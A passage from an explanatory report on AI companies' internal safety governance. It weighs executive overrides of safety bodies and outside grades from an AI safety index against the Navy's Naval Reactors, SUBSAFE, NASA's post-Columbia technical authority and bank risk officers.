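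The companies do worst on consequences for bypassing a safety body. Sharma wants any bypass reported promptly to the responsible board committee and followed by a corrective plan and clear penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to investigate breaches of their policies and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but neither specifies a penalty for an executive who ignores an objection. The naval order doesn't set one either. Anthropic must notify its board of a serious breach, which partly meets Sharma's demand for prompt reporting. State fines and a possible lawsuit by California's attorney general add some outside pressure. At Google, it would be hard even to establish that a bypass had happened.

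Customers could impose some of the missing consequences for overriding a safety body. Sharma advises businesses that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections materially change, a right to have the problem fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. A bank or hospital that could leave after an unexplained override might worry a chief executive more than a state fine.

### How do outsiders rate the companies?

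The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator and gave every company a letter grade in each area. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

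The scores for the three companies with safety bodies in this comparison were:

- Anthropic: C+ overall (2.66), with a B for governance and accountability and a B- for its safety framework.
- OpenAI: C overall (2.28), with a C for governance and a C+ for its framework.
- Google DeepMind: C overall (2.01), with a C- for governance and a C for its framework.

Anthropic's B for governance was the highest in the group, and no company other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got more than a D+. In the winter 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+ overall and Google DeepMind had a C (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). OpenAI's drop is smaller than it looks, because its score is only 0.02 below the usual mark for a C+.

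The reviewers found some of the gaps that appear in the ten-day case. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the advisory group. They also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives, and recommended that the lab appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. They urged Anthropic to restore the promise to pause that it had weakened in February 2026. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

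Ending the override at OpenAI would help less than it seems if done alone, because Altman or his delegate could still choose the group's members every year and pick its chair. A veto would be a stronger check if the committee appointed the members and chair.

Anthropic got a better governance grade than OpenAI, even though OpenAI's committee has a clearer legal power to stop a launch than Anthropic's officer does. Both judgements can be right, because the index covers much more than the power to block. It includes whistleblowing policies, for example, and Anthropic has published a good deal about how staff can report problems.

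The grades rely heavily on what companies disclose, which may disadvantage those with good unpublished rules. The institute supplemented the public record with a survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The three companies discussed here were among the five that responded. The panel also has a link to the companies' critics, since one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose members helped write the critical report on OpenAI's foundation.

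The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a wide split. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, three weeks after Kolter testified about the committee's two requests for delay. The summer grades therefore don't reflect how the companies behaved during the attack on Hugging Face, the pause over Astra or Anthropic's IPO, which all came later.

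## Does the Naval Reactors comparison hold for AI companies?

In the ten-day case, the submarine stayed in port until the director of Naval Reactors certified its new core. No AI company had a rule as clear. Whether a company should want one depends on whether this kind of authority makes a technology safer and whether it could work in a business with customers and competitors. Evidence from the Navy, NASA and American banks suggests, but doesn't prove, that such authority helps.

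### The Navy's safety record

The Navy's reactors had run for more than 7,600 reactor-years and driven ships over 177 million miles by the end of 2024, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which includes Naval Reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) puts the distance at more than 179 million miles by April 2026. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a space shuttle, reported more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. A programme summary in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* counts 273 reactors over the programme's history and describes all their years of operation as safe.

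This is an impressive record, but it can't show that the risk is close to zero. If the true rate were one accident in every 2,500 reactor-years, the Navy would have had about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 7,600 reactor-years without one. With the 97 reactors it operates now, that rate would mean an accident roughly every 26 years.

Reactor safety is also only part of submarine safety. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968.

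The director's authority is one of several possible reasons for the program's safety record. The reactors are small, fairly simple and stable by design, so crews don't have to react immediately when conditions change. Enlisted operators spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School and another 24 weeks training on a working reactor, then have to qualify again on their ship. The Bettis and Knolls laboratories employ nearly 8,000 people who work only on naval propulsion, and the government pays for it all.

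Some of these advantages came from the authority itself. Hyman Rickover tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine *Seawolf*, but pressurised water worked better, and the Navy has used it in every later design. Rickover also built the training system. This makes it very hard to say how much of the record comes from one person having the final say. An AI company that copied only the veto would be adopting something whose separate effect nobody has measured.

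### What NASA took from the Navy

NASA tried to copy some of this authority after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off during the launch and hit the spacecraft. The accident investigation board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for pictures of the damage to *Columbia*, managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed.

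The shuttle programme's managers controlled the schedule, the budget, safety, the technical requirements and any exceptions to those requirements. The safety staff got most of their funding from the programme they were checking and were largely silent during the flight. NASA had identified 4,222 hazards that could each destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

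After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, a commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office but didn't give its head that authority. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of "three keys" to every launch, so that it could stop any of them. The board that later investigated the *Columbia* accident thought this idea was imperfect, but agreed that an independent group should be able to shut down preparations for a flight.

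The board held up two Navy programmes as models, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. The Navy started SUBSAFE two months after it lost the *Thresher*, to prevent flooding in submarines and help crews recover from it. The Navy limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvring until it passed an independent recertification. To depart from a SUBSAFE requirement, a programme manager needs approval from both the organisation that sets the requirement and the one that verifies compliance. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office set the requirements at the time, described the programme to Congress (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

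The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set the technical standards, have the sole right to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The board may have chosen its model partly because of its staff. Theron Bradley, its executive secretary, had spent 33 years at Naval Reactors headquarters, and five members of its analysis and support team had also worked in the naval programme, according to the entry on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in NR-HA, an online archive. But NASA was interested before the accident. In August 2002 it formed a joint team with the Navy to study SUBSAFE and later Naval Reactors, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003). In testimony after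 the accident, published by NR-HA, the director of Naval Reactors explained the naval programme but declined to suggest changes at NASA.

### How NASA built its technical authority and then changed it

Sean O'Keefe, NASA's head, called the technical authority one of the board's most difficult recommendations. SpaceNews reported that in 2004 he chose a retired rear admiral, Walter Cantrell, to help establish it. That November, Rex Geveden became both chief engineer and director of the new authority. He replaced Bradley, who had been chief engineer since 2002, according to SpaceNews. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) described Geveden as the voice missing from the deliberations before *Columbia* flew, and reported that he now had an independent budget and a part in approving launches.

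NASA delegated the authority to "warrant holders", experts who were each responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, or for an engineering discipline. A headquarters fund paid for their work. They had equal standing with programme managers only on human safety, and headquarters settled disagreements.

This arrangement lasted about a year. In 2006 a new NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, began replacing the warrant holders and moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's field centres. NASA dropped the word "independent" from the authority's name. Programme managers still couldn't change the safety requirements, and engineers had a separate line of command up to the administrator. Griffin's version was simpler, and it gave the job to engineers who knew the hardware. But those engineers now worked under centre directors who had responsibilities besides safety.

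Most of Griffin's version is still in place. Technical authorities approve waivers of the requirements they are responsible for, but the programme manager "remains responsible for the safe conduct" of the project, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*. In the Navy, by contrast, the director is responsible for reactor safety. In 2017 NASA began an internal review of whether its system still met the board's intent, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018).

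It is hard to tell how much the reform helped. The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia*, until 2011, without losing another crew. But NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 more flights without a loss was about two in three. NASA had also made many changes besides the reform.

The most recent test was Boeing's Starliner capsule, which took two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024. Its propulsion system failed on the approach, and the crew temporarily lost full control. NASA decided that the capsule wasn't safe enough to bring them home, so the astronauts waited more than eight months and returned on another spacecraft. NASA could still refuse a risky flight, even after putting its reputation behind the project.

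The investigation into the Starliner flight was much more critical. In February 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and had put the crew at risk, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). NASA's inspector general found that the agency had taken 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. A week after Isaacman's announcement, NASA's outside safety panel warned that staff losses, leadership changes and uncertain budgets could weaken technical oversight. It asked for independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The Columbia accident board had made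 similar requests 23 years earlier.

### Do stronger risk officers make banks safer?

Banks are more like AI companies than Naval Reactors is, because they have shareholders and competitors. There are also enough banks to compare statistically, which is impossible with a single navy.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The index took account of the chief risk officer's seniority and pay relative to the chief executive's, as well as the board's oversight of risk. For an earlier working paper, they collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies.

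Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had less exposure to rare, extreme losses (tail risk) during it. They also had fewer bad loans and better operating and stock market performance. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score was followed by lower tail risk and higher returns on assets, other things being equal.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, in which case the officer wouldn't be the cause. In their working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli addressed part of this problem by controlling for size, profitability, governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, comparing each company with itself over time, and allowing for the possibility that past risk had shaped its risk controls. These steps can't rule out that a change of attitude at the top both strengthened the risk officer and reduced risk-taking.

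The index also measures status and independence, not a right to refuse a loan or a trade. It is therefore more direct evidence for giving a safety officer seniority, good pay and an attentive board than for giving one a veto.

A bank can also appoint a risk officer just for show. After the 2008 financial crisis, American law required large banks to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, points out that banks might comply and still treat the requirements as a nuisance. An AI company could treat its safety body the same way.

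### Should the person who designs a model also certify it?

The director of Naval Reactors sets the technical requirements for reactors and is also responsible for their safety, while most AI safety bodies review a model that other people built. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw an advantage in combining these roles rather than leaving safety to a separate office that only oversees the work. Someone who shapes a design can fix a flaw years before launch, but a reviewer may not find it until customers are already waiting.

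But the shuttle's managers also had technical control and responsibility for safety, and they did badly. The important difference is probably that they also had to keep the shuttle on schedule and within its budget. The naval director has a budget too, but the fleet's commanders are the ones who need the ship by a particular date. The chief executive of an AI company is in much the same position as the shuttle's managers, responsible for the model's launch date, revenue and safety. Giving the head of model development the last word on safety would make this problem worse unless someone else took over the launch schedule.

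Reviewers can also be effective when they didn't design the product. The Columbia board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and tells it in a formal letter whether each one is ready to launch. It has its own laboratories and no cost or schedule to protect. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches the corporation had reviewed, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The two groups of launches may have differed in other ways, but this is a good precedent for a safety body that can't redesign the product. It would be hard to match, because the corporation had 2,200 technical staff.

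### Can anyone certify a model without agreed standards?

Engineers broadly agree on what a reactor failure looks like. Naval Reactors analyses how an accident could damage the plant, harm people and contaminate the environment, and it can measure all three. AI companies have no comparable agreement on what counts as a failure. For example, they ask whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a weapon, and two careful experts could disagree about the same test results.

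The most serious objection to the comparison is that an officer who refuses to approve a model may have only an informed suspicion, whereas one who refuses to certify a reactor can cite a measurement and a limit. A chief executive who overrules the AI officer might therefore be acting reasonably.

However, vague standards make it more important to settle who decides. NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about whether the foam was a safety problem, and the managers' optimistic view prevailed because no independent person had the job of deciding. The technical authority was meant to decide such questions. It could also set the burden of proof. The board thought managers should have to show that a flight was safe, but at NASA the engineers had to show that it wasn't. An AI safety officer could require managers to show that a release is safe, even without an agreed threshold.

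Rickover believed that responsibility could "only reside and inhere in a single individual", and he took charge before standards for naval reactors existed. When the Navy set up his office in 1948, nobody knew how to build a reactor for a ship, so his staff had to develop the materials and components and write the specifications as they went. This weakens the claim that a technology must mature before one person can have authority over it. But scientists already understood the theory of nuclear power in 1948, and nobody has an equally good theory of how a new AI model will behave.

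A powerful officer could be wrong or make too many enemies. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* calls Rickover "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry". If an AI officer blocked a model and nothing bad happened, nobody would know whether the officer had prevented a disaster or wasted several months.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare frontier AI with fields such as nuclear power and aviation software, and argue that secrecy about testing, safeguards and governance makes it hard to verify companies' safety claims or establish liability. Requiring an officer to record the reasons for each approval and refusal would give auditors and courts something to check.

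### Can a safety veto survive competition?

The Navy had a dangerous rival in the Soviet Union, but it never had to worry about losing customers to another supplier if it delayed a reactor. AI companies do worry that competitors will release similar models if they delay their own, and this was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause. If the worry is justified, a veto modelled on the Navy's could make one company's models safer without making the world any safer.

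Evidence from NASA and the banks complicates this argument. The shuttle had no commercial competitor, yet its managers were under pressure to launch on time for the International Space Station. Banks do compete, and those with stronger risk officers took fewer extreme risks and earned higher returns. But governments supervised all of these banks, which limits how much a reckless bank can gain, and they supervise AI companies far less.

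Other researchers have drawn a different lesson from nuclear power. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied nuclear power and aviation and credited groups of companies with much of the improvement in safety. This fits AI better in one respect, because it deals with the fear of being the only company to slow down. RAND, a research organisation, has set out four ways to get frontier AI companies to meet security standards:

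- The government enforces standards for high-risk developers.
- The government authorises developers whose models federal agencies may use.
- An industry group certifies companies that comply.
- Companies regulate themselves, with the government sharing intelligence and expertise.

Three of the four put the checks outside the company. Outside checks and a strong internal officer would work well together, because an industry standard gives the officer something to enforce, and a company with such an officer is less likely to treat the standard as a formality.

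### Which powers could a company copy?

An AI company could copy several of the naval programme's narrower powers, but it can't copy the programme's decades of experience or state funding, and it can't choose and train everyone who uses its product.

| Power | Where it comes from | What it could mean at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Sole right to grant exceptions | The Columbia board's recommendation to NASA | One named person must approve any skipped or late safety test |
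| Separate funding | The same recommendation | The board of directors sets the budget for safety testing |
| Limits until certification | SUBSAFE | Only vetted users get a model until its safeguards pass their tests |
| Two approvals for a departure from the rules | SUBSAFE | The people who write a safety requirement and those who verify it must both agree to relax it |
| A duty to look for dissent | Naval Reactors | If nobody objects to a launch, managers must make the case against it themselves |

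None of these rights requires an agreed definition of a safe model, and most wouldn't delay a launch by much. The right to grant exceptions is probably the most useful. Companies already miss deadlines and leave steps out of their tests, as Anthropic did in 2024, and under this rule the people running late couldn't grant themselves exceptions.

The permanence of the Naval Reactors director's authority is the hardest feature for an AI company to copy. NASA's administrator created an independent authority after a national inquiry into seven deaths recommended it, and the next administrator redesigned it without needing to ask Congress. An AI company's board could reduce the risk of such changes by putting the officer's powers in the company's charter and requiring public notice and a waiting period before anyone could weaken them. The officer would then have time to object while the old rules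 still applied.
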